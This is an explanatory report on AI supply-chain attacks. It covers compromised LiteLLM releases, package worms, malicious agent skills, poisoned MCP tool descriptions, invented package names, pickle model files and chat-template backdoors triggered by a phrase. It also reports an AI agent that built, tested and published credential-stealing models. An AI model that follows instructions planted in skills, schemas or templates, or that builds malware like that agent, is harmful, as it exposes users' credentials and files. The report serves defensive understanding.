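# Securing AI supply chains without enforceable security standards

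## What an AI supply chain is and when a security standard is enforceable

An AI supply chain consists of the outside components that an AI system depends on, from its training data to the running product, and the services that build and deliver those components. Most organisations take a model from one supplier, data from another and a lot of ordinary software from people they have never dealt with. An attacker who corrupts one widely used component can therefore reach the organisations that build on it without breaking into any of them directly.

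The idea comes from conventional software. Security Magazine's *CISA and NIST release new interagency resource* (2021) gives the example of the SolarWinds Orion attack, in which intruders got into a software vendor's network and altered its product before it shipped, so that customers installed the malicious code themselves. AI systems have the same exposure because they are software, and they add new kinds of dependency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists data collection and third-party models and plugins among these.

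Much of the advice on preventing such attacks is voluntary, and people disagree about whether voluntary measures can be enough without enforced standards. The disagreement is hard to settle while "supply chain", "compromise" and "standard" each have several meanings.

### A company chatbot and its parts

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that answers questions about leave and expenses. The chatbot runs on an open-weight model, which means the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download.

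An employee's question goes first to a gateway, a program that checks who is asking and forwards the request to a model. Behind the gateway, serving software such as vLLM loads the model onto graphics processors and computes the reply. Both programs rely on packages, bundles of reusable code that developers download from a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package that the developers list as a requirement is a direct dependency. The packages it needs in turn are transitive dependencies, which nobody at the company chose. All of this is usually distributed as a container image, a file that bundles a program with what it needs to run.

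The model file came from another registry, most likely Hugging Face, along with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. The company may well have downloaded a quantized copy, with weights rounded to lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that such copies often have the same name as the original although their numerical behaviour differs.

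Further back in the supply chain, the model is probably a fine-tune, meaning that a developer took base weights and trained them further on a smaller dataset, for example to make the model follow instructions. Some developers ship a fine-tune as an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was made for, and the software doesn't check that they match. The base weights came from one of the few organisations that can afford to train a model from scratch. The supply chain also includes the training data, which contains text collected from the web and, for most chatbots, human judgements about which answers are better.

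The chatbot uses other components while it runs. It has a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation, and it looks up passages in the staff handbook. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) counts both texts among a product's "ingredients". The chatbot may also have agent tools, which are programs the model can call to check an employee's remaining leave or file a claim. Each tool comes with a schema, a description of what the tool does and which inputs it takes, which the model relies on to choose what to call. The cloud service that rents out the processors and stores the logs is also a component. A company can instead send its questions over an API (application programming interface) to a model on a provider's machines. It then never holds the weights and may be unable to inspect the model's inner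 workings.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traces a real AI supply chain from ML-Mamba, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, to two models on Hugging Face, and from those models to two named training datasets. Anyone who installs ML-Mamba relies on whoever compiled the datasets, probably without knowing that they exist.

Cesarano and Monperrus sort the software into four layers. The first three follow the order in which a system is built: data acquisition, training, and integration and inference (everything from the finished weights to the reply on the screen). The fourth, which they call the cross-cutting substrate, consists of containers, build systems, monitoring and the operating system. It underlies the other three, so one compromised build system can affect data, training and the live product together. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply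 chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ), instead divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. It is joint guidance issued in March 2026 by security agencies from eight countries, including Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

"AI supply chain" can also mean the network of companies, universities and public bodies that supply one another with chips, models, data and money. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way and identifies about 9,700 such organisations from public documents. It calls a supplier "upstream" and the recipient of its product "downstream". Both terms are also useful for components, but a map of organisations does not show which version of each package is on the chatbot owner's servers.

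### Symbolic and trained artifacts

An artifact is any stored object that passes along the chain, such as a dataset, a model file, a package or a container image. Cesarano and Monperrus consider the distinction between symbolic and trained artifacts the most important one for security.

Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates, configuration files and container images, contain behaviour that somebody wrote down. A reviewer can read one, compare two versions line by line, or regenerate it from its source. Trained artifacts, which include base weights, fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies, get their behaviour from a learning process. A reviewer who compares two versions of a model file sees billions of numbers, many of them slightly different, and cannot tell from the differences how the second model will behave differently. Rerunning the training does not help either,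 because two runs of the same procedure give different weights. The usual software methods of verification and versioning were designed for artifacts without that problem.

Datasets fit the division poorly, and Cesarano and Monperrus do not place them on either side. Anyone can read a single entry in a dataset, but nobody reads five billion of them, and doing so would not show what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

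The same researchers' measurement shows that readability has limits for code too. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in the four layers. They used a language model to help propose candidates and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then used each project's own package manager to work out its dependencies.

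| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects in the stack | 48 |
| Direct dependencies those projects declare | 4,664 |
| Packages after following every transitive dependency | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Further lines that arrive through dependencies | 309 million |
| Total | about 392 million |

For every line of code in the projects an operator chooses, nearly four more come from code the operator did not choose. One full-time human reviewer, reading a thousand lines an hour, would need close to two centuries to read all of this code. The substrate accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, so most of the code in those projects is not specific to AI.

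The figure illustrates scale and is not an average. The chatbot's owner does not train base models and would run only part of such a stack, though its suppliers run much of the rest. The count is too low in other respects, because the researchers did not follow transitive dependencies for components written in C and C++, and the dependency graph leaves out links that appear only when a program runs, such as those to graphics drivers. The count also covers only software, not the weights or the training data.

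### What counts as a compromise

From here on, "compromise" means a deliberate, unauthorised change to a component that makes it serve an attacker. Many published definitions are wider. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studies "adversarial or accidental conditions". That scope suits a survey of developers' complaints, but it suits a discussion of defences less well, because a defence against accidents can fail completely against an attacker.

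An accidental vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could exploit. The attack on Ultralytics, an AI software package, involved both a vulnerability and a compromise. Attackers exploited a template injection flaw, which was the vulnerability, to publish altered versions of the package that secretly mined cryptocurrency, which were the compromise. The two call for nearly opposite responses, because the way to fix a vulnerability is to install the update quickly, but the update may itself be the compromise.

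A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past the restrictions its developer set. It does not change the model file or affect other users' copies. Stealing a model's weights also leaves the model unchanged, because the thief only copies them and customers still receive the genuine model. NIST accordingly classes this theft as a breach of privacy, separate from violations of integrity, in which an attacker makes a system work against its intended purpose. However, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the networking company Cisco, includes model extraction in its list of 22 AI supply chain threats, alongside poisoned data and hijacked packages.

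The badly trained model is the hardest of these to tell apart in practice. Skewed or mislabelled data can produce a model that gives wrong answers on some subject, and so can poisoning, where somebody plants training data to get that result. The joint guidance classifies skewed or mislabelled data as "not an intentional attack" and poisoning as malicious. The weights may look the same in both cases. Only evidence of how the data got there can distinguish them, which is one reason records of origin matter so much for trained artifacts.

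Two harder cases depend on the meaning of "unauthorised". The first is a provider that silently changes the model behind its API. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4 had to recognise prime numbers. It was right 84% of the time at first and only 51% of the time three months later, and customers had no changelog and no older version to return to. The effect could be as disruptive as sabotage for a company that had tuned its prompts to the old behaviour. But the change was a failure of reliability and notice rather than a compromise, because the provider was entitled to change its own model and there is no sign that the change served anyone hostile to the customers.

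A developer who plants a backdoor in its own model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present, has compromised the model even though the developer authorised the change. The authorisation that counts has to come from the people who rely on the component. NIST describes this attack, in which somebody offers a maliciously designed model for others to build on. A company that downloads a model accepts what its publisher has disclosed, which does not include a hidden trigger. The silent update may also fall outside what users accepted, but it is not a compromise because it was not made to serve an attacker. The backdoor is both unauthorised and made to serve an attacker. It is also the worst case for any defence that only confirms who published a file, because the publisher is the attacker.

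American courts are now considering a version of this question. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work it considered authorised under the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A month earlier a judge in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different rule, was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

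The statute, as quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's (2026) note on the designation, concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. An open disagreement with a supplier about permitted uses fits those words poorly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the Washington court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own wording indicates other threats. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still treated that request as open. Whatever the outcome, "supply chain risk" in American law may cover more than "compromise" does in this report, where a supplier that secretly altered its model to work against a customer would have compromised it, but one that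 openly limits its model has a contract dispute with the customer.

### When a standard is enforceable

A standard is enforceable when it has four parts: a stated requirement, a test that shows whether someone meets it, an inspector entitled to apply the test, and a consequence for failing. For example, a standard might require a restaurant refrigerator to stay at 5 °C or colder, with a thermometer as the test. The same requirement can appear in a leaflet, a certification scheme, a contract or a statute, with quite different force in each.

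| Where the rule appears | Who may inspect | What follows a failure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance: a leaflet on kitchen hygiene | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| Voluntary certification: a hygiene badge | An auditor whom the restaurant pays | The restaurant loses the badge | Restaurants that apply |
| Contract: a hotel buys meals from the restaurant | The hotel, if the contract lets it in | The hotel withholds payment or leaves | This one restaurant |
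| Law: a food safety act | A public inspector | A fine or closure | Every restaurant |

An enforceable standard is therefore not the same as a legal one. A contract with a right of inspection has all four parts, while a statute that no agency has the power to check lacks one. Certification falls somewhere between, since a restaurant that expects to fail can choose not to apply. Law reaches further than either because it also binds restaurants that nobody would have certified and whose customers never thought to ask for a contract.

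The agencies' joint guidance belongs in the first row. The agencies advise organisations to require a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a product's components) and to check files against published hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). They leave each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise, and they name no inspector or penalty. However, they recommend writing security requirements and audit rights into contracts, and a company that does so moves those requirements into the third row.

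For AI, the difficult part of enforcing a standard is often testing whether it has been met. A requirement that the model file match the published hash is easy to test, because anyone can compute the hash and compare. A requirement that the model contain no backdoor is much harder, because hidden behaviour cannot simply be read from a trained model's weights. A legislature could enact that second requirement, appoint inspectors and set fines, but the inspectors would have no reliable way to test for compliance. They could check how the developer worked, for instance who had access to the training machines and where the data came from, but a developer might pass every one of those checks and still ship a model with a backdoor.

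## Hijacked packages, release pipelines and agent add-ons

Attackers can do a lot of damage to AI systems without altering a model's weights or poisoning its training data. They did this in March 2026 and again in October, when they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that does the same job as the one in front of the company chatbot. Both times, the software stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it.

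### Why AI tooling is a rich target

A gateway sends requests to several model providers, so it must hold a key for each. Many teams run LiteLLM on their own servers to reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and local models through one interface. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that this puts an AI system's most valuable keys in one place. A thief can use them to run models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Agent platforms may hold credentials that are even more useful to a thief. An agent that files expense claims needs a login to the expenses system, and one that writes software needs permission to change code.

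Some owners barely protect these programs. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) describes scanning roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet with a colleague at the cloud security company Wiz. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

The way packages work also helps attackers. A package can run code when it is installed, with the same access to files and keys as the person or server installing it, and again whenever a program loads it. Python, the language of most AI tooling, also reads configuration files ending in .pth each time it starts, and executes certain lines in them. A package that adds such a file can run its code whenever any Python program starts on the machine, even if nobody uses the package. The servers that build and test software are particularly exposed, because they install packages many times a day and often hold the credentials for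 publishing the result.

### March 2026: a security scanner opens the way

The first attack on LiteLLM started in Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their release pipeline, the automated system that builds, signs and publishes each new version.

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the compromise of Trivy to a GitHub workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs when something happens in a project. This type of workflow responds to changes proposed by outsiders but runs with the project's own permissions. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a malicious release on 19 March. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy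 inside GitHub workflows. A tag is a label for one version of the code, and whoever controls the project can move it. Pipelines that used a redirected tag to get an older version therefore received the malicious one.

LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to an exact version or file hash, so its pipeline fetched the altered copy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names two further causes. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held the keys for publishing to PyPI and to container registries as permanent secrets. The scanner could therefore read the keys, although it didn't need them. A LiteLLM maintainer added in *Tell HN*, a Hacker News discussion, that the maintainers' accounts had two-factor login. This made no difference, because a publishing token works without the second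 factor.

The attackers used the stolen token to upload two LiteLLM versions on 24 March, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they appear to have uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's own pipeline. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

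Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which made the code run every time Python started. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, remote login keys, and whatever else it found in environment variables, where programs commonly keep secrets. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

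The .pth file also exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how a developer named McMahon, whose computer froze this way, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer. At 12:44, according to Integrity360, this attacker responded by flooding the public report on GitHub with automated comments and using maintainers' accounts to close it as "not planned".

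Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say they were up for "about 40 minutes" before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked further downloads. That is hard to believe, because on Integrity360's timeline McMahon made his discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. The same timeline puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. lilMONSTER, a security consultancy that summarised PyPI's incident report, gives the figure as 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI imposed the quarantine and keeps the logs, so about two and a half hours is probably the best figure, although it comes second-hand. LiteLLM told users to treat any unpinned installation up to 16:00 UTC as suspect, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

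LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its build pinned every dependency to a known version. People who installed LiteLLM without pinning a version during those hours got the malware. So did some people who hadn't installed it directly. SOCRadar lists several AI tools, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, that installed it as an unpinned transitive dependency.

The LiteLLM compromise was part of a longer campaign. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, then to a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, then to LiteLLM and, on 27 March, to the Python package of the telecoms company Telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. Trivy and the Checkmarx product are both security scanners, which make good entry points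 because they run inside so many other projects' pipelines.

### October 2026: the project's own pipeline publishes the malware

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, traces the second compromise of LiteLLM to a mistake on 27 May. Somebody at the company saved a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to GitHub projects. Staff noticed the error quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But they never revoked the master key, so any copy that someone had already made would still work.

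On 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to submit their work, and LiteLLM had given the platform one belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation rather than setting up a restricted account for them. The attacker took that token and gained owner's rights over every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but not when the change is made with that type of token.

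The attacker then planted automated jobs in internal repositories and used them to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. In LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI models.

To publish malware under LiteLLM's name, the attacker had to make the release tool fetch the package from a malicious repository. The attacker first proposed this change through the normal approval process, but the repository's rules blocked it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch those rules off and made the change directly.

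LiteLLM also normally required an authorised engineer to start each release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" it, so the signature correctly identified the release's source but did not indicate that it contained malware. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, and the version was frozen on PyPI at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to that registry. Cornelißen reports that general labels such as "latest"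 and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image in the meantime. A server set to fetch the newest image would therefore have installed the malware automatically, although the official images had been the safe option in March.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes malware made up of two programs, one that stole credentials and another that gave the attacker continuing access to the machine. Both ran every time Python started. Cornelißen adds that the first program also read the model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

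Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Deleting the package could not undo that, and victims had to replace every key the affected machine could reach. Martin's 26 October report describes the attacker as unidentified. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

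### Why the safeguards added after March did not hold

After the March attack, LiteLLM brought in Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, deleted about 6,000 old code branches and began to rebuild its release pipeline. The table compares the main technical measures that Dholakia and Jaff announced in March with the events that Jensen and Wang describe.

| Measure announced after March | Attack it was meant to stop | What happened in October |
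|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing | A compromised tool reads the publishing keys | The attacker came in through an agent platform outside the pipeline |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | A thief uploads with a stolen permanent token | The official pipeline did the uploading |
| Signed releases | Somebody publishes or swaps files without going through LiteLLM | The official pipeline signed the malicious version |
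| Build dependencies pinned to exact hashes | An altered outside package enters the build | The attacker changed where the release tool got LiteLLM itself |

These measures would have made the March attack much harder to repeat. But they all protect the pipeline from outsiders, and in October the attacker had the rights of the organisation's owner. The failures that mattered were more ordinary ones by LiteLLM, which left a leaked key working, gave an experimental system far more power than it needed, and loosened its strictest approval rule to save time.

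The later account does not show that the security controls were independent, although LiteLLM stated on the day of the attack that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The owner's token could switch off the repository's restrictions, and Jensen and Wang concede that it could also have removed the release approval. Controls like these add little protection once somebody has stolen that token. Jensen and Wang think the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to leave a less conspicuous trail in the logs. If so, the relaxed rule made the attack harder to notice, but the attack might have succeeded without it.

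Outside certification didn't catch the problem either. On 8 September LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company's security controls worked over a period of time. By then, the leaked master key had been valid for more than three months. The audit may have covered an earlier period, and auditors only sample a company's records, so they could easily miss a single key that somebody forgot to revoke.

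### Worms that spread through publishing rights

A worm, which is malware that spreads by itself, automates the use of stolen publishing tokens. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for registry credentials. It finds the other packages those credentials can publish, adds itself to them and releases them as routine updates. When other developers install the updates, the worm repeats the process with their credentials. Hundreds of developers may use each infected package, so the worm can spread faster than people can report it.

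The first version of Shai-Hulud, the best-known worm family, struck npm in September 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported more than 500 compromised packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The worm searched for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and posted the ones it found in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could also take them.

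A second version followed that November. It ran before installation had finished, so testing a package after installing it was too late. Researchers at the software company GitLab also found that if the worm lost access to both GitHub and npm, it tried to delete the user's files. This complicates the response, because defenders normally start by cutting off a worm's access.

A further wave of attacks in May 2026 also hit AI packages. The security company Aikido discovered it on 11 May and named it "Mini Shai-Hulud". According to LiteLLM's notice about the attack, it affected over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the package that Python programs use to call the models of the French developer Mistral. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package. LiteLLM also sends requests to Mistral's models, but it was not affected because it contacts Mistral's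 service directly and had never installed the package.

These worms depend on credentials that can publish a new version without a person confirming it. Registries can limit such credentials, and users can wait a few days before installing new releases.

### Agent skills: instructions that act as code

Agent skills give attackers another route. A skill is a folder with instructions for doing a particular task, such as filling in a tax form. The instructions are in a main text file, written in plain language, and the folder often includes scripts. People share skills through registries, much as they share packages.

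A skill's instructions work like code because the agent acts on them. An agent that can read files and run commands might follow a sentence telling it to copy a password file to a website, with the same result as if a program had done it. Conventional malware scanners can miss such a sentence because they look for known malicious code, and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways. A person can read the text, which makes a skill a symbolic artifact in the terms of Cesarano and Monperrus, but its effect still depends on the model, since one model may refuse an instruction that another follows.

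Three studies from early 2026 tried to count malicious agent skills. Koi Security, in *ClawHavoc* (2026), audited every skill then on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. It judged 341 of them malicious and traced 335 of those to a single campaign. Typically the skill looked useful, but its instructions had the user first install a "prerequisite" that was actually a password-stealing program. Snyk, in *ToxicSkills* (2026), ran an automated scan of skills from ClawHub and a second registry and had people review the suspicious ones. Both companies sell security products. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the academic study *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, examined a much larger sample from two community registries and counted a skill as malicious only after verifying its behaviour.

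| Study | Who did it | Skills examined | Confirmed as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawHavoc* | Vendor | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| *ToxicSkills* | Vendor | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | Academic researchers | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The highest share is about 75 times the lowest. Differences in timing and method probably explain more of this gap than vendors' incentive to present a large problem. Koi examined one new registry in the middle of a campaign, and without that campaign its count would have been six. The academic sample was far larger and its test stricter, so it may have missed malicious skills that showed no malicious behavior during testing. One actor was also behind 54% of the cases Liu and colleagues confirmed. Because a few attackers are responsible for so many skills, the share depends heavily on whether one of them has just uploaded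 a batch, and none of these figures should be read as a stable rate.

Much larger percentages also circulate, but most of them measure something else. An earlier paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Agent Skills in the Wild*, analysed 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them. That figure includes careless work by honest developers, such as a script that requests more access than it needs. The paper classed about 5% of the skills as suspicious enough to suggest malicious intent.

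### Tool servers

Agents often get their tools from separate programs called tool servers. Most of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced so that any model could use any tool. Attackers can abuse them in several ways.

The simplest attack through an agent add-on is to change what the tool does. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, had worked as expected for fifteen versions. The next version added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every message to the package's developer. Anyone who reviewed an earlier version would have approved it, and the agent's behaviour would have looked the same to its user after the change.

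A tool's schema can also contain the attack, because the model reads it while the user usually sees only the tool's name. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also included instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, so the tool's own code did not have to break into anything.

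Starting a tool server is also risky. When the server runs on the same machine as the agent, a configuration entry contains the command that launches it. On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published an advisory about Anthropic's MCP software kit. According to LiteLLM's notice, the kit's component for local servers "runs whatever command it's handed", so anyone able to add a tool server could run any program on that machine. In LiteLLM's case an attacker first needed a valid key to the gateway, and the company has since restricted the feature to administrators. In September Shriki reported a separate flaw in LiteLLM's own MCP interface, which accepted a made-up token as a valid login on hundreds of public gateways. Both vulnerabilities are accidental, so the remedy is to update promptly, but updating also carries a risk because the same project shipped malware in its updates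 twice this year.

### Invented package names

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which of these names a model tends to recommend and publish malware under one of them. A developer who follows the model's recommendation then installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelt names.

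Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often AI models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models made up 205,474 different names in total. Those models are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer.

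The attack is practical only if a model repeats its mistakes, because an attacker has to register the invented name in advance. The researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, had already noticed that models recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist under that name, and had uploaded an empty package with that name as a harmless test. It got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and he found the mistaken install command in public instructions from the Chinese company Alibaba.

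A developer who looks up an unfamiliar package before installing it may notice that it is a week old and has no history. A coding agent with permission to install packages may skip that check. Checking that the package name exists in the registry gives no protection once an attacker has registered it.

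## Model files that run code or carry hidden instructions

Loading a model file can run code from it, depending on the format. Careful developers treat packages and tool servers as programs, but a model file seems safer because it mostly holds weights, which do nothing until other software computes with them. Even when loading the file doesn't run code from it, the download may include a separate program or a template that adds to the model's instructions.

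### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

For years most Python developers saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects in a file. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, relies on it for files that end in .bin, .pt or .pth. (These .pth files have nothing to do with the configuration files in the LiteLLM attacks.)

A pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a Python function. Legitimate files use these calls to recreate complicated objects. An attacker can instead call a function that runs system commands, and the commands run as soon as somebody loads the model. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face that worked this way.

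Code in a model file is "not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, so scanners can't reject every file that contains it. They have to classify function calls as safe or dangerous, and they sometimes get it wrong. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model that had no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The size alone should have raised suspicion, because a real language model takes up at least hundreds of megabytes. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days.

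A safetensors file contains no steps for the loader to execute. It has a header listing the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), followed by the numbers. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), the loader also rejects any file whose listed tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker cannot attach a program to the end.

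GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, packs the weights, the tokenizer, the settings and a chat template into a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) puts its share of the quantized models on Hugging Face at about 89.5%. Most original developers publish only full-precision weights, so volunteers make many of the GGUF files that people run.

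### Custom loading code

Weights need a program that arranges them into a working model. Libraries such as Hugging Face's transformers include that program for common designs. A developer with an unusual design can put Python files next to the weights, and the library will run them if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. Loading the model then runs a stranger's code, whatever format the weights are in.

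The option protects users only if the library enforces it. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three serious flaws that the security company Zafran found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in a later one. One flaw let an attacker change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Another let a file with a particular name pass the check and run. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May, six weeks after Zafran reported the first two, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran sees the same weakness behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which exploited dataset processing. In its view, people treat everything in a repository as passive data when some of it can run.

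Attackers can also persuade people to run a script. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (May 2026) described a repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and added a loading script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer, which investigated the repository, thought someone might have artificially inflated the download count, and most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository looked automatically generated.

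### An AI agent that published malicious models

In November 2026 JFrog, which sells security scanning, found an AI agent publishing malicious models on its own account. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's post of 24 November, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*.

That day a new account uploaded what looked like a small Llama model. Instead of weights, the repository contained a credential stealer that could start through custom loading code, two pickle files, or a chat template that tried to break out of the restricted environment in which templates normally run. PyTorch 2.6 and later block such pickle files by default, and transformers blocks the template's escape attempt, although some other serving software does not. Neither protection stops the custom code once a user has allowed it.

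Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the machine where it was made and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an API key, a database password and a task list. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the files while running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had covered other criminal uses of ARTEX. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent in this case.

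The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a tokenizer loader behaved. Five hours after the first model, it published a second, which had no weights for a pickle scanner to examine and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Although JFrog found no sign of a real victim, an agent had built a malicious model, tested it and produced a stealthier version within hours.

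The stealer also sent the stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, and a company that downloads models has to allow connections to that site. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### How a chat template adds text the user never sees

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show where the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies begin. A chat template is the small program that assembles this text before every reply. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because features such as tool use require different text in different cases.

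An attacker can take a popular model, add a few lines to its template and publish the result as another copy. This creates a backdoor in readable code without changing the model's weights. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues studied, the added lines check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template inserts an extra instruction before the operator's system prompt. If it doesn't, the template produces exactly the same text as the original. The chat window shows only the messages, so the user never sees the added instruction.

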